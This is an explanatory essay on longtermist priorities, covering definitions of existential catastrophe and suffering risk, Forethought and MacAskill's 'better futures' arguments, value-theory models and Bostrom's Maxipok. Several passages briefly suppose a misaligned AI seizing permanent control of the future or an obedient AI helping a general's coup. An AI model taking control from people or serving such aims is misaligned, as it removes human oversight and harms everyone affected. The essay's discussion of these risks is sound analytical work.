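# AI Safety, Survival and the Quality of the Long-Run Future: Which Should Come First, and Where Suffering Risks Enter

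## Extinction, existential catastrophe, suffering risk and a good future

Longtermism is the view that people should care a great deal about how their decisions affect the far future, because most of the beings who will ever live may live then. Longtermists tend to think that advanced artificial intelligence will do much to shape that future, but they disagree about what to work on first. A longtermist donor could fund research to stop AI systems from taking control away from humans. The same money could instead go towards better institutions for the world after advanced AI arrives, such as rules for settling space or legal rights for machines that can feel, or towards preventing suffering on a vast scale.

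The dispute is partly about facts and partly about values. In *Introducing Better Futures* (2025), the philosopher William MacAskill thinks that humanity will probably survive this century but that its future will then fall far short of what it could have been. If so, there is more to gain from improving the future than from making survival more likely, though he is unsure how much anyone can do to improve it. In the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Reducing Risks of Astronomical Suffering* (2016), David Althaus and Lukas Gloor argue that if preventing suffering matters more than creating happiness, reducing the risk of vast suffering should come before preventing extinction, because survival also makes such suffering possible. They also complain that writers often use "existential risk" and "extinction risk" interchangeably, which hides the disagreement.

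### What extinction leaves out

Human extinction is the end of humans and all their descendants, including successor species and people whose minds run on computers. Total extinction is the end of all intelligent life that began on Earth, including AI, so human extinction can happen without it, for example if AI survives.

Hilary Greaves (2023), in *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, argues that the end of the human species is the wrong thing to focus on. Humanity will inevitably die out, if only because the universe will eventually be unable to support life, so only an early end can be a catastrophe. It also would not be a disaster in itself if *Homo sapiens* evolved into something else or another kind of being took humanity's place, provided the successors had the intelligence and high degree of sentience (the capacity to feel) that she thinks make humans special. Even an AI that felt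 nothing might be an acceptable successor if it went on to create large numbers of other beings with good lives.

Extinction is also too narrow a test. A nuclear war could leave its survivors permanently at subsistence level, and a totalitarian regime could rule forever over miserable subjects. Humanity survives in both cases, but each could be nearly as bad as extinction. *Existential Risks*, a 2002 paper by Nick Bostrom, covers such cases by defining an existential risk as one whose bad outcome "would either annihilate Earth-originating intelligent life or permanently and drastically curtail its potential". An existential catastrophe is that outcome. Bostrom also based a rule of thumb on the concept, Maxipok, under which altruists should maximise the probability of avoiding existential catastrophe.

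Greaves considers three readings of "potential" and concludes that expected value is the one that works. The first reading is the value of the best future that remains possible, but almost nothing destroys potential in that sense. She imagines a world dictatorship that will very probably last until humanity ends but has about a 1% chance of falling. The best future is still possible, so on this reading humanity has lost nothing. The second reading is how well things would go if humanity acted as well as it could. This does not count the dictatorship as a loss either, because the problem with the dictatorship is that humanity will not act that way.

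The expected value of an uncertain future is the average of the values it might have, each weighted by its probability. A future with a one-in-four chance of being worth 80 and a three-in-four chance of being worth nothing has an expected value of 20. Greaves defines an existential catastrophe as an event that brings about the permanent loss of a large fraction of humanity's expected value, and she takes the cost of immediate, painless extinction as the whole of which this is a fraction. Leaving permanence aside, an event C qualifies if

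E[V] − E_C[V] > α (E[V] − E_X[V])

Here E[V] is the expected value of the future as things stand, E_C[V] is what it would be if C happened, and E_X[V] is what it would be if humanity went painlessly extinct at once. The threshold α is a large fraction; Greaves suggests 90% but would accept 50%. For example, suppose extinction is worth 0 and today's expected value is 100. If the dictatorship leaves a 1% chance of getting back to 100 and is otherwise worth nothing, expected value falls to 1. That 99% loss is above either threshold, so the dictatorship counts as an existential catastrophe.

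Greaves takes "if C happened" to be about what an event would cause, not what it would be evidence of. In her example, AI keeps a dictatorship in power permanently, but only the inner circle knows this and everyone else still has hope. If the public found out, they would expect a much worse future, but the harm would have come from the takeover, not the discovery. To separate what an event causes from what it reveals, Greaves uses counterfactual imaging, a technique from decision theory.

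Greaves's formula compares the badness of events with that of extinction, so it picks out terrible events only if extinction is itself terrible. She grants that this claim about extinction is controversial. Views that give strong priority to reducing suffering are less likely to imply it, and she leaves open what comparison people who hold those views should use. This limitation matters for the donor's choice because the third option appeals most to those people.

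### Three cases

| Case | Human extinction? | Total extinction? | Existential catastrophe? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A pandemic kills every human, and another species later builds a civilisation | Yes | No | Depends on how likely and how good a successor was |
| An AI takes over but keeps humans alive | No | No | Yes, if the AI's future is nearly worthless |
| A world dictatorship becomes permanent | No | No | Yes, if it destroys most of the future's value |

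The pandemic case has the least familiar result. Earth will stay habitable for hundreds of millions of years, and Forethought's *The Basic Case for Better Futures* (2025), the technical supplement to MacAskill's essays, rates it more likely than not that nonhuman life would develop a civilisation in humanity's absence. If the chance is 60%, a figure chosen only for illustration, and the new civilisation would do as well as the old one would have, the pandemic removes 40% of expected value, which falls short even of Greaves's lower threshold. Many people will find this conclusion cold. It depends on counting value without regard to species, and on a guess about evolution for which there is very little evidence.

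AI takeover means that AI systems permanently take control of the future from humans, whether or not humans die. Forethought's essay *Beyond Existential Risk* (2026) gives the example of a misaligned superintelligence that conserves *Homo sapiens* much as humans have conserved giant pandas. Humans survive but have no say in the future, and the AI creates one with almost no value. If the AI killed everyone instead, that would be human extinction but not total extinction, because the AI is itself an intelligence that began on Earth.

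Whether the dictatorship counts as an existential catastrophe depends almost entirely on how long it lasts. Bostrom classed a Nazi-style Reich that lasted a decade as an "endurable" risk, extremely horrible but not existential, since humanity could eventually recover. For a catastrophe to count as existential, Greaves requires only a high enough probability, not certainty, that humanity will never recover.

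Under these distinctions, preventing an AI takeover does little to change the chance of total extinction, because a takeover would normally leave an AI civilisation behind. Although many people think of this work as preventing extinction, it mainly changes who shapes the future and how good that future is. Forethought observes that if "survival" meant only avoiding a future worth exactly zero, almost all current longtermist work would arguably count as improving futures in which Earth-originating life survives. Even someone whose chief aim is to stop a superintelligence from killing every human would then be working on the quality of the future, which is not how most people in the field would describe themselves. Forethought avoids this result by stipulating that a future with value close to zero counts as a failure to survive.

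### One scale for all outcomes

Forethought defines the value of a future as the difference that Earth-originating intelligent life makes to the value of the universe. On its scale, total extinction has a value of 0 and the best feasible future has a value of 1. Forethought defines the best feasible future as the one at the 99.99th percentile of one's own probability distribution over value. "Near zero" means within 0.1 percentage points of 0. An AI takeover that fills space with worthless things falls in or close to that range.

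MacAskill puts what he calls a common-sense utopia near the low end of the same scale, not far above the present day. Such a society would be like today's but free from its most glaring flaws and rich in what people now want. Many people would put it much higher, and the size of their disagreement with him will affect how much they would sacrifice to improve a future that humanity already seems likely to reach.

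The scale also runs below zero, to futures so bad that it would be better if Earth-originating life had ended. A person who gives suffering great weight will put more futures there than a classical utilitarian, who counts happiness and suffering equally. Zero is only a point of comparison and does not mean that extinction is harmless, since if the future would have been good, extinction loses all of that value. Forethought notes that aliens might otherwise have settled the same stars and used them well. In that case, an AI that spread worthless structures across space would score well below zero, because it would displace something better. Forethought therefore moves the baseline so that a worthless AI takeover counts as roughly zero.

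### Suffering risk

A suffering risk, or s-risk, is a risk of suffering on an enormous scale, but writers have measured that scale in two ways. Althaus and Gloor write of suffering in "cosmically significant amounts", by which they mean significant relative to the expected future suffering that we could influence. Max Daniel, in a 2017 talk that the Center on Long-Term Risk published as *S-risks*, compared it with past suffering. He said it must be severe, cosmic in scale and vastly greater than all suffering on Earth so far. Tobias Baumann (2017) also makes the comparison with the past.

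The two tests can give different results. Suppose all past suffering amounts to 1 unit and the future will probably contain 100,000. An event that adds 100 units passes Daniel's test because that is a hundred times all past suffering, but it adds only a thousandth to expected future suffering, so it is doubtful that it passes the other test. The comparison with the past is easier to grasp, and its threshold does not change when forecasts do. The comparison with the future is better for setting priorities because it picks out the events that would make a large difference to the total. Oddly, though, the worse one expects the future to be, the harder it is for any single event to qualify.

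Most of the scenarios involve digital minds, which run on computers and may have experiences that matter morally. No one knows whether such minds can suffer. DiGiovanni, in *Beginner’s guide to reducing s-risks*, says that some theories of consciousness allow it and that the matter is controversial. If they can, the number suffering could be immense. Baumann points out that people have no reliable way to detect feeling in systems very unlike human brains. He measures the seriousness of a risk by its expected value, which is its scope multiplied by its probability, so an unlikely event can still matter a great deal if it is large enough.

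Sources differ on whether every s-risk is also an existential risk. LessWrong's *Risks of astronomical suffering (s-risks)* says they all are, because vast suffering would permanently and drastically curtail the potential of intelligent life. Daniel also introduces s-risks as a subclass of existential risks, but he allows an exception. If a universe were one quarter suffering and three quarters happiness, and the happiness outweighed the suffering, it might fulfill humanity's potential and still contain suffering on a cosmic scale. Althaus and Gloor consider adding 10²⁵ unhappy beings to a future that already holds 10³⁵ happy ones, which leaves ten billion happy beings for every unhappy one. They call this an s-risk but not an existential risk.

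Greaves gives a different kind of exception in a deliberately unrealistic example. A sadist in this century creates an astronomical number of people who experience nothing but torture. They leave no descendants, the sadist dies, and after 2200 life returns to normal. The loss of value could be as great as that from extinction, but it is not permanent in the way that concerns most writers, so a definition of existential catastrophe with a suitable permanence condition would exclude it.

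An s-risk is therefore an existential risk when the suffering, or whatever produces it, would permanently destroy a large share of the future's expected value. How many s-risks qualify depends on how much happiness one thinks it takes to make up for a given amount of suffering. The mixed universe that a classical utilitarian would rate highly might have negative value on a suffering-focused view. MacAskill classes s-risks under the quality of the futures in which humanity survives, which groups together two very different projects, making good futures better and preventing terrible ones.

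### What alignment does not settle

An AI system is aligned if it tries to do what its developers or users intend, and corrigible if it accepts correction, retraining and shutdown by the people responsible for it. A system can have both properties and still serve a bad intention. Suppose a general asks an aligned AI to find and disable everyone who might resist his coup. The AI understands what he wants and does it well. It may also be fully corrigible, since it would stop if he told it to.

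An aim can lead to suffering without being malicious. Baumann observes that factory farming came from economic incentives and technical feasibility, not from a wish to hurt animals. A company might likewise ask its AI for the cheapest possible digital workforce and get one that suffers, because nobody considered whether it could suffer. This is one reason DiGiovanni holds that solving alignment would not be enough to prevent s-risks from AI. It is also why MacAskill wants advanced AI to have good, reflective values, not just corrigibility. His proposal is also risky, because someone has to decide which values are good.

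These mistakes matter most if they last. Lock-in occurs when values, institutions or a distribution of power become effectively permanent. *Beyond Existential Risk* treats the arrival of artificial general intelligence (AI with broadly human-level abilities) as one likely moment of lock-in, particularly if control passes from humans to AI. Decisions about a world government, the rights of digital beings and the ownership of resources in space could follow. The donor's second option is largely an attempt to influence those decisions or delay them until people are better prepared.

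The time left to choose depends on when such AI arrives. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, MacAskill said that he took seriously the idea of human-level AI within three to five years, with a very rapid rise in capabilities soon after. In a 2022 survey that DiGiovanni cites, machine-learning researchers gave a median date of 2059 for machines that could do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, though four years is a long time in this field. Forethought concedes that research on better futures may take years to produce results, as AI safety did, and that it looks comparatively stronger if general AI is at least three years away. A donor who expects general AI sooner has a reason to give quickly, but also a reason to prefer established fields that can already put the money to use.

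## What a good future requires

Common-sense utopia is an imagined future in which about a hundred billion people are alive at any time, all of them very happy and free to do almost anything that does not harm others. People bargain instead of going to war, Earth's wild places have recovered, and animals and digital minds suffer very little. *No Easy Eutopia* (Moorhouse and MacAskill, 2025) uses this example to ask how much has to go right for the future to be near the best possible. Many people would feel that such a world is nearly as good as a future can get. If what matters is that people live the lives they want, almost regardless of which lives those are, wealth and freedom should be enough.

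Moorhouse and MacAskill disagree, and their scale for measuring value shows what accepting their view involves. Extinction is 0 and the best feasible future is 1, so a future is worth 0.3 if it is as good as a gamble with a 30% chance of the best feasible future and a 70% chance of extinction. A future worth more than 0.5 is "mostly great", and one worth more than 0.9 is near-best, or a "eutopia". Anyone who puts common-sense utopia below 0.1 must therefore think that a 10% chance of the best feasible future and a 90% chance of extinction is better than a guaranteed common-sense utopia. In *How hard to achieve is eutopia?*, a short summary of the essay, they admit that their own intuitions go strongly against that gamble, but they conclude that those intuitions are mistaken. A person could agree with them about value and still think it wrong to take such a risk with other people's lives.

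### Flaws that wealth would not cure

Moorhouse and MacAskill argue that since the invention of farming, most people have lived in societies with slavery, the subjugation of women, cruel punishments or rigid ranks of birth, and that often not even the victims saw that these things were wrong. They blame prevailing moral beliefs, not a lack of resources, and think we are in no better position today. Tens of billions of farmed animals live in misery every year, which may be enough to cancel most or all of the gains in human wellbeing over the last few centuries. The world as it is also falls short on almost every moral view. Opponents of abortion object to more than 70 million abortions a year, cosmopolitans see millions of children dying of easily preventable diseases, and most religions hold that most people follow the wrong faith.

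These complaints cannot all be right, since some contradict each other. But if even one is right, the world has a grave flaw that most people do not see. We cannot infer from the history that such flaws will last. Moorhouse and MacAskill grant that someone in chronic pain may have a bad life now but a nearly ideal one once cured, and greater wealth might do the same for society. They therefore need a second premise, that a rich and free society could still go badly wrong in many separate ways.

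The table lists five open questions and two opposite mistakes for each. Whether an entry is a mistake depends on which moral view is right, so no choice is safe under every moral view.

| Open question | One possible mistake | The opposite mistake |
|---|---|---|
| Digital minds | People own them like software, and they live far worse lives than they could | They get full voting rights, soon outnumber humans, and human values lose their influence |
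| Population ethics | A small, very happy population, when a vast one would contain far more wellbeing | A vast population of brief or mediocre lives that fall below the level at which a life adds value |
| Wellbeing | Blissful beings without knowledge, friendship or freedom | Rich lives of striving and achievement, when only pleasant experience matters |
| Animals | Farming continues on an industrial scale | People end wild animals' suffering by destroying ecosystems that have value in themselves |
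| Space | Settlers fill galaxies that should have stayed wild | Galaxies stay empty that could have held flourishing lives |

Other questions concern inequality, how much the variety of lives matters, and whether a liberal society might ban the most valuable goods, as nearly every country now bans most recreational drugs. Some mistakes about what is valuable could cause very large losses. In a case adapted from Forethought's *Better Futures*, people in 2100 discount the value of each later year by 2%. They can gain one unit of value immediately by giving up half a unit in every year from 2300 until a million years have passed. With discounting, the losses add up to about 0.44 units, so they accept. If they were wrong to discount, they gave up nearly 500,000 units to gain one.

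The people in such a future might not be unhappy about it. Few people today feel that the world is worse for not having more people in it, and future people might engineer their children to be satisfied with circumstances that are mediocre compared with what was possible.

### Value as a product of factors

To show how a single flaw could do so much damage, Moorhouse and MacAskill model the value of the future as a product, with one factor for each question:

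V = f₁ × f₂ × … × f_N

Each factor runs from 0 to 1. If there are ten factors and society gets each of them 80% right, V is 0.8¹⁰, or about 11% of the value of a perfect future. Society would need to score about 93% on every factor for the future to be mostly great, and about 99% for it to be near-best. A single low score can also remove most of the value. In an example from Forethought, six factors score 0.94, 0.98, 0.03, 0.89, 0.99 and 0.87. Their average is 0.78, but their product is only 0.021.

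Moorhouse and MacAskill also consider scores that are independent of each other and equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. With N factors, the average value is then 2⁻ᴺ. For five factors that is about 0.03, and only one future in a thousand has a value above about 0.48.

They call this a toy model, and its results depend heavily on the assumption that the five scores are independent. A society that reflects carefully about digital minds will probably do the same about animals. If the scores always moved together, the average value would be one sixth instead of one thirty-second. The chance of a score above 0.5 would rise from less than one in a thousand to about 13%, so most futures would still lose most of their value. Real societies presumably fall somewhere between independence and perfect correlation.

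Multiplying the scores is harder to justify, because it implies that a future that fails completely on one count has no value, however well everything else goes. That is right for some failures. If only conscious experience matters, a future without conscious beings has no value. It is much less plausible for inequality, since a very unequal world of happy people is surely worth something. If happiness can partly make up for a lack of variety or equality, averaging the scores may be a better guide than multiplying them, and ten scores of 80% would then give 80%. Moorhouse and MacAskill compare the future to a person whose life is excellent apart from severe depression, and whose wellbeing may be nearer the average than the best. This is a fair point, but such a life still has value.

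The factors also come from moral views that cannot all be true. If pleasure is all that matters, autonomy and the appreciation of beauty are not factors in the product unless they affect pleasure. A longer list of disagreements therefore does not make the target proportionally smaller. The number ten is only an illustration, and no one knows how to count the factors.

### The best future as a yardstick

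Some objections are to the scale itself. The ten-factor example compares the future with a perfect one, but even the best *feasible* future will have flaws. If it scores 95% on each factor, it has about 60% of the value of a perfect future, and a future that scores 80% on each has 18% of the value of the best feasible one, rather than 11%. Another objection concerns Forethought's definition of the best feasible future as the 99.99th percentile of how things might go. If that probability distribution were simply one's own current guess, anything that improved every possible future would also raise the standard, and humanity would never seem to get closer to it. To avoid this, Forethought imagines the distribution of a much better-informed observer and holds it fixed, but nobody can say how high the resulting standard is.

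Moorhouse raised a different worry about his own approach in April 2026, while answering readers in the *Better Futures Discussion Thread* on the Effective Altruism Forum. He thinks that expressing a future's value as a fraction of the best future's may be correct but sets the wrong mood. A future worth one hundred-thousandth of the best sounds barren and hollow, but it might be vastly better than today's world, and its joy and freedom would be real.

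Moorhouse and MacAskill also try to explain why a near-best future feels within reach. People tend to think that life would be almost perfect if they had one more thing, but once they get it, they want another. We may be making the same mistake about utopia. This habit could also mislead in the other direction, because people who had grown used to a wonderful world would be poor judges of how good it was.

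### Which moral views make the target narrow

Besides using the product model, Moorhouse and MacAskill support the conclusion by asking how good likely futures would be under different theories of value if nobody made more effort than today to find and promote the best outcome. They call a theory "fussy" if mostly-great futures would be very rare among these, say under 1%, and "easygoing" if they would be common.

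A theory is linear in resources if twice the resources, equally well used, produce twice the value. The standard example is total utilitarianism, on which the value of a world is the sum of the wellbeing in it. About 20 billion galaxies are within humanity's reach, so on a linear theory, an ideal society that filled only the Milky Way would achieve about one 20-billionth of the best feasible value. Common-sense utopia, which stays within one solar system, would achieve far less.

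On a linear theory, scale alone is not enough. Moorhouse and MacAskill expect a few uses of matter to produce much more value than almost all the others, much as a few people hold a large share of the world's wealth. Their evidence includes a survey in which over half the respondents rated their most intense experience at least twice as intense as their second most intense. The survey is weak evidence about minds that nobody has yet built. But they argue that uncertainty is sufficient, because our expectations should already reflect the possibility that a few uses are far more valuable than the rest. A mostly great future would then have to use most of the reachable universe for almost exactly the right thing.

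Linear theories of value imply that a 0.001% chance of a near-best future, with extinction otherwise, is far better than a guaranteed common-sense utopia. Many people will take this as a reason to reject them. A bounded theory avoids this implication by capping value, so that a good enough world leaves little room for improvement. It might seem that on any bounded theory, a wide range of futures would count as near-best.

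Most do not, because of what the ceiling applies to. If it applies to the value of the whole universe, which probably contains vastly many other civilisations, then everything humanity could ever do covers only a tiny stretch of the curve. A tiny stretch of a smooth curve is almost straight, so the theory is linear in practice. To avoid this, the ceiling has to apply to the difference humanity makes, and it has to be low enough for humanity to get near it.

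It matters how the theory combines goods and bads. Let g be the amount of good in a future, b the amount of bad, and f a function that levels off as amounts grow. The separate method applies f to each amount and adds the results, giving f(g) + f(−b). The joint method subtracts the bad from the good before applying f, giving f(g − b). Moorhouse and MacAskill compare a future with 10 units of good and 1 of bad to a future with 5 units of good and no bad. For illustration, take f(x) = x/(1 + |x|), which levels off at 1 for goods and −1 for bads. The mixed future is better on the joint method, at 0.90 against 0.83, but much worse on the separate method, at 0.41 against 0.83.

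The separate method makes the target extremely narrow. Suppose that common-sense utopia around a single star is halfway to the ceiling, and that the theory treats goods and bads symmetrically. If a civilisation settles all 10²² reachable stars and puts one part in 10²² of its resources to bad use, it produces a whole star system's worth of bads, which is enough to go halfway to the floor. The total then cannot exceed half of the possible value, so the future would fail to be mostly great however good the rest of it was.

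The joint method is the only one that Moorhouse and MacAskill find easygoing, and they think it has serious problems. Under this method, a future counts as mostly great if the good exactly balances the bad across millions of galaxies and there is also one common-sense utopia around a single star. Without that utopia, the same future would be no better than extinction. If such a theory also sets no limit on how bad a future can be, it may favour extinction, because even a small chance of a terrible future outweighs a large chance of a near-best one.

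These problems are real, but Moorhouse and MacAskill reject the easygoing theory for its strange implications while keeping linear theories on which a 0.001% chance of a near-best future is more valuable than the certainty of a wonderful world. Someone can reasonably keep the easygoing theory if they are more confident that common-sense utopia is nearly ideal than that good and bad galaxies should never balance out. A wide target would also support Dichotomy, the claim that possible futures cluster near worthless or near best.

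Anyone unsure which theory is right needs some way to average them. Moorhouse and MacAskill give equal weight to three theories, an unbounded one on which common-sense utopia is worth almost nothing and two bounded ones on which it is worth 0.8. If the gap in value between extinction and the best feasible future is set to the same size on all three, the average is about 0.53, which makes common-sense utopia mostly great. They reject this method because they find one of its implications absurd. Around the 1920s, astronomers began to learn that the reachable universe was over a billion times larger than they had thought. Under this method, that discovery would have cut the unbounded theory's influence on choices with stakes of a known size to less than a billionth of what it had been. The methods Moorhouse and MacAskill prefer give the unbounded theory more influence and so support the view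 that a great future is a narrow target.

The choice of method can reverse a practical decision. A cautious option offers a 90% chance of common-sense utopia, with 5% each for eutopia and extinction. A bold option offers a 70% chance of eutopia, with 20% for extinction and 10% for dystopia. On the method they reject, the bold option is far worse than extinction, because one of the bounded theories has no lower limit on value, and on that theory the worst future is 10,000 times as bad as the best is good. Comparing the theories in pairs, using outcomes on which both agree, makes the bold option far better than the cautious one. They draw no firm conclusion, and it seems hard to justify one.

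### Whether people will converge on the right values

A narrow target need not be hard to hit if people aim at it. Very few ways of shaping metal produce an aircraft, yet aircraft are common because engineers set out to build them. Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025) considers whether people might aim at the good in this way once they have advanced AI to help them.

In the most hopeful case, most people with power would come to hold the right moral view and want to act on it. Even a world dictator might then create a mostly great future, and a surprising number of people who read drafts of the essay believed this. Such convergence requires people who want to do whatever is best and will change course when they learn what that is. Ordinary good intentions are not enough, since someone who helps the poor out of concern for them might continue even after learning that something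 else would do more good.

Health, wealth and freedom are useful for almost any purpose, so people's agreement that they are good is weaker evidence of shared values than it seems. Once everyone has plenty of all three, people who think pleasure is what matters will want to build very different lives from people who think satisfied preferences matter. Forethought compares them to two walkers who set out from the same spot and must still be close together after ten metres, but may be very far apart after a hundred miles.

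The history of moral progress gives little reassurance that future values will be good. We judge that progress by standards that the same history gave us. Liberal values may also have spread because they suited industrial economies, in which case they could lose ground when human labour no longer has economic value. And much of the progress happened because mistreated people protested. The roughly 200 million chickens that humans slaughter each day cannot protest, and people could design digital minds that never complain.

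Advanced AI could help by correcting the factual errors and faulty reasoning that cause much moral disagreement. It might also reason about ethics better than any human, but people would still have to want its advice. Politicians pick advisers who share their outlook, and a man buying his partner a birthday present may suspect that endless reflection would lead him to give the money to strangers, yet still buy the present. Great wealth might make people more generous, since selfish wants are easier to satisfy, though some, such as the wish to own more galaxies than a rival, have no limit. So far, wealth has not had much of this effect. Billionaires hold about $16 trillion, which would yield $800 billion a year at a 5% return, and they give away about $50 billion a year, or 6% of that yield.

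Forethought's main argument concerns the nature of morality. If moral realism is true, there are moral facts that do not depend on what anyone thinks, and good reasoners may well find them. But these facts may be strange and unwelcome, and people could learn them and not care, or avoid learning them for fear of having to act on them. If realism is false, and what is good depends on what each person would want after reflection, people will care about the answers but have little reason to reach the same ones. Even two classical utilitarians would have to agree on what pleasure is, which physical structures produce it most efficiently, and which of a vast range of possible experiences are best.

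Both halves of this argument are uncertain. The claim about realism is a guess about what would motivate people with far more time and help than anyone has had. The claim about the alternative assumes that only a narrow range of futures would be good. On an easygoing view, which counts many futures as good, rough agreement would be enough.

People who would have converged might also never get the chance. Humanity could die out first, or competition could shape the future in ways nobody chose. False beliefs could spread and become impossible to correct, and an early lock-in could prevent later generations from changing course.

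### Whether trade would be enough

Forethought is more hopeful about a world in which only some people, perhaps as few as one in a million, aim at the good and trade with everyone else. If most people want common-sense utopia and a minority are total utilitarians, the majority could have the Milky Way and the minority all the other galaxies, and each group would get nearly everything it wanted. Groups could also share resources. For example, people who value bliss and people who value wisdom might agree to create beings that are both very blissful and very wise. Advanced AI could make such deals easier by finding them and making contracts binding.

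Trade works best between people who want different things. Two groups that both value worship but disagree about which god to worship have less to offer each other than either has to offer an environmentalist. People with linear preferences also have less to offer each other, because they all want as many galaxies as possible, each for their own purpose. If the right moral view is linear, the share of the galaxies its supporters get depends mostly on how many resources they control before trading starts. At present, altruists are unusually likely to have preferences on a cosmic scale. Forethought's rough guess is that if one person in a thousand is altruistic, about one in a hundred people with linear preferences will be. That would leave altruists with a small part of the universe, and they might not agree among themselves.

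Trade also needs a reasonable spread of power. If only a handful of people have power, there may be no one to bargain for the right view. A majority could ban what a minority values most. Timing also matters, because people who would now settle for a comfortable life may want galaxies too once they are immensely rich. All the gains from trade could disappear if groups used threats to extort concessions.

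Forethought doubts that self-interest would produce a good future if no one aimed for one. Self-interest has made the world much richer, although few people set out to enrich the whole world. But selfish people have no reason to create happy lives that do not benefit them, and they might create miserable digital servants if that benefited them.

In his earlier book *What We Owe the Future*, MacAskill thought that the expected value of the future, if humanity survives, was less than 1% of what it could be. The arguments about convergence and trade first raised his estimate to nearly 10%, and after closer study he settled on 5% to 10%. These figures are his personal judgement, not the result of a calculation. The new estimate is at least five times the old one, but it still implies an expected loss of at least 90% of the possible value.

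Forethought uses a rough calculation to argue against seeking power for oneself, even if other people are unlikely to share one's values. Someone with a billionth of the world's power who increased it a hundredfold, in a world where nobody converges, would gain about a millionth of what total power could achieve. In a world where many kinds of mind do converge, the future might be worth 10% of the best if humanity survives. Raising the chance of survival by one in a hundred thousand would do as much good, and Forethought thinks a person who devoted a lifetime to it could do better than that.

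One reader in the *Better Futures Discussion Thread* accepted that the target is narrow, but noted that Forethought itself thinks humanity will probably miss it. The reader preferred to treat society as a ship already at sea and improve it so that it moves reliably towards better waters, even if it never reaches the ideal. The philosopher Gerald Gaus made a similar case against aiming at ideals in *The Tyranny of the Ideal*. The disagreement may be smaller than it appears, because on Moorhouse and MacAskill's scale a rise from 10% to 20% of the best is worth as much as a rise from 45% to 55%, even though only the second crosses the line into a mostly great future. But on a linear theory even a small chance of the best outcome can outweigh steady improvement, and the reader suspected that the case for aiming at the target depends on gambles of this kind.

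A commenter on *How hard to achieve is eutopia?* doubted that the essay's questions affect what to do now, arguing that if people solve alignment and someone well-intentioned controls the first advanced AI, there will be time to answer them afterwards. A co-author replied that the questions do matter, but conceded that it is still unclear how much anyone can do about them.

### Other visions of life after advanced AI

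*Mapping Positive Visions of Post-AGI Futures*, a survey on the Effective Altruism Forum, presents similar choices between an ideal and a process. Some visions describe where society should end up. In a "cosmic bargain", humans accept a limited part of the universe and AI systems take the rest. It is unclear why a superintelligence would agree to this or keep to the agreement. If people could understand its motives well enough to trust it, they could probably have built an aligned AI in the first place. The philosopher David Pearce hopes to redesign biology so that minds feel varying degrees of bliss and no longer suffer, which will appeal most to people who give great weight to suffering.

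Other visions set out conditions in which people can keep choosing. Liberal pluralism lets communities pursue their own ideals as long as anyone may leave, but protecting that right requires an authority that no one can leave. MacAskill's viatopia is a stage on the way to a near-best future, whatever that turns out to be. Another group of writers expects abundance to make cooperation more attractive than conflict, with AI agents negotiating on everyone's behalf with little effort. This depends on resources being easier to defend than to seize.

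"Stratified Utopia" comes closest to Forethought's hopes for trade. Ordinary human life would continue on and around Earth, and people with stranger and larger ambitions would take the more distant galaxies. Since the two groups want different things, each might get about 99% of what it wants. Moorhouse thinks a bargain might also be possible between people who want the future to stay recognisably human and people who hope for worthy successors very different from us. However, he expects the two to disagree deeply about what should happen after advanced AI arrives.

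Most of these schemes assume that people will at some point have enough. An actor who wants every galaxy never will, and will eventually want the galaxies where other people live. The survey considers the reply that such actors would still rather trade than fight, and that the rest of society could restrain them while they are weak. But trade works only while there are spare resources, and restraint requires institutions strong enough to hold back opponents who may be far more capable. Few of the visions explain how to build those institutions while AI is advancing fastest and control of the future is undecided.

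## Whether avoiding existential catastrophe is nearly all that matters

Humanity could survive this century and still lose most of the potential value of its future. Bostrom's Maxipok principle is nevertheless that altruists should concentrate on preventing existential catastrophe. He developed it after first asking how fast to develop technology.

### Speed, safety and Maxipok

A civilisation that had settled space could use the energy of stars to support people, but the stars burn whether or not anyone uses it. In *Astronomical Waste*, Bostrom (2003) estimated how many potential lives are lost by delaying settlement. The Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that includes the Milky Way, contains about 10¹³ stars. If computers powered by one star could perform 10⁴² operations a second, and simulating a human mind takes 10¹⁷ operations a second, the supercluster could support about 10³⁸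 simulated lives per century. Even if each star supported only ten billion biological humans, every second of delay would mean more than ten trillion fewer lives.

These numbers seem to favour developing technology as fast as possible. Bostrom concluded that safety matters far more than speed, because galaxies last for billions of years and nothing people do now is likely to change the date of settlement by more than years or decades. Suppose the resources stay usable for a billion years. One extra percentage point of probability that anyone ever uses them is then worth 1% of a billion years, so it would justify a delay of ten million years. For standard utilitarians, he wrote, reducing existential risk should be "priority number one, two, three and four". (According to *Astronomical waste*, a reference entry with the same title, writers now mostly use the phrase for expansion that fails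 or goes wrong, and less often for expansion that comes late.)

In *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (2013), Bostrom made a similar calculation without space settlement or digital minds. If a billion people live on Earth at any time for another billion years, and each lives for a century, there are 10¹⁶ lives to come. Reducing existential risk by a millionth of one percentage point would then save a hundred million lives in expectation. Taken together, the two papers suggest this argument:

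1. The future could contain an astronomical number of worthwhile lives.
2. Those lives count in full, whenever people live them and however many others there are.
3. An existential catastrophe would permanently forfeit most of their value, while a delay would forfeit very little.
4. People alive now can change the probability of an existential catastrophe.
5. Nothing else they can do would change the expected value of the long-run future by a comparable amount.
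6. Therefore, anyone pursuing the impartial good should maximise the probability of an outcome without existential catastrophe (Maxipok).

Bostrom's claim that lives count in full allows for views on which relationships, character or beauty matter as well as happiness, and for some discounting of later goods, provided that a significant part of what is valuable keeps adding up as the population grows. The argument changes for someone who thinks we have obligations only to people who exist now or will exist whatever we do. On that view, extinction in 2003 would have cut about 40 years from each of six billion lives, a disaster on roughly the scale of world poverty or disease. If some people alive today might live long enough to enjoy the settlement of space, they have far more to lose from extinction. But they could also die of old age while waiting, so someone who holds this view has to balance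 reducing the risk of extinction against settling space sooner.

The argument's weak point is the claim that nothing else is nearly as important as avoiding existential catastrophe. Bostrom's 2003 paper compares this goal only with faster progress, and does not address how much anyone could gain by making the surviving civilisation better. Bostrom was cautious about the conclusion himself, and in 2013 described Maxipok as at best "a rule of thumb or a prima facie suggestion". He also wrote, in a passage that MacAskill and Guive Assadi quote in *Beyond Existential Risk*, that the concept of existential risk is most useful if likely futures divide fairly sharply into very good and very bad ones.

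### Existential impact and trajectory impact

MacAskill and Assadi separate two ways in which an action can improve the future. They compare an action x with a baseline b, in which a person simply wastes the time or money. P is the probability that no existential catastrophe occurs, and K is the expected value of the future if none does. With the value of a catastrophe set at zero, the gain in expected value from x is

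ΔEV = (P_x − P_b)K_b + P_x(K_x − K_b)

They call the first term the action's existential impact, because it comes from changing the chance of catastrophe. The second term is its trajectory impact, which comes from changing how good the future is if there is no catastrophe.

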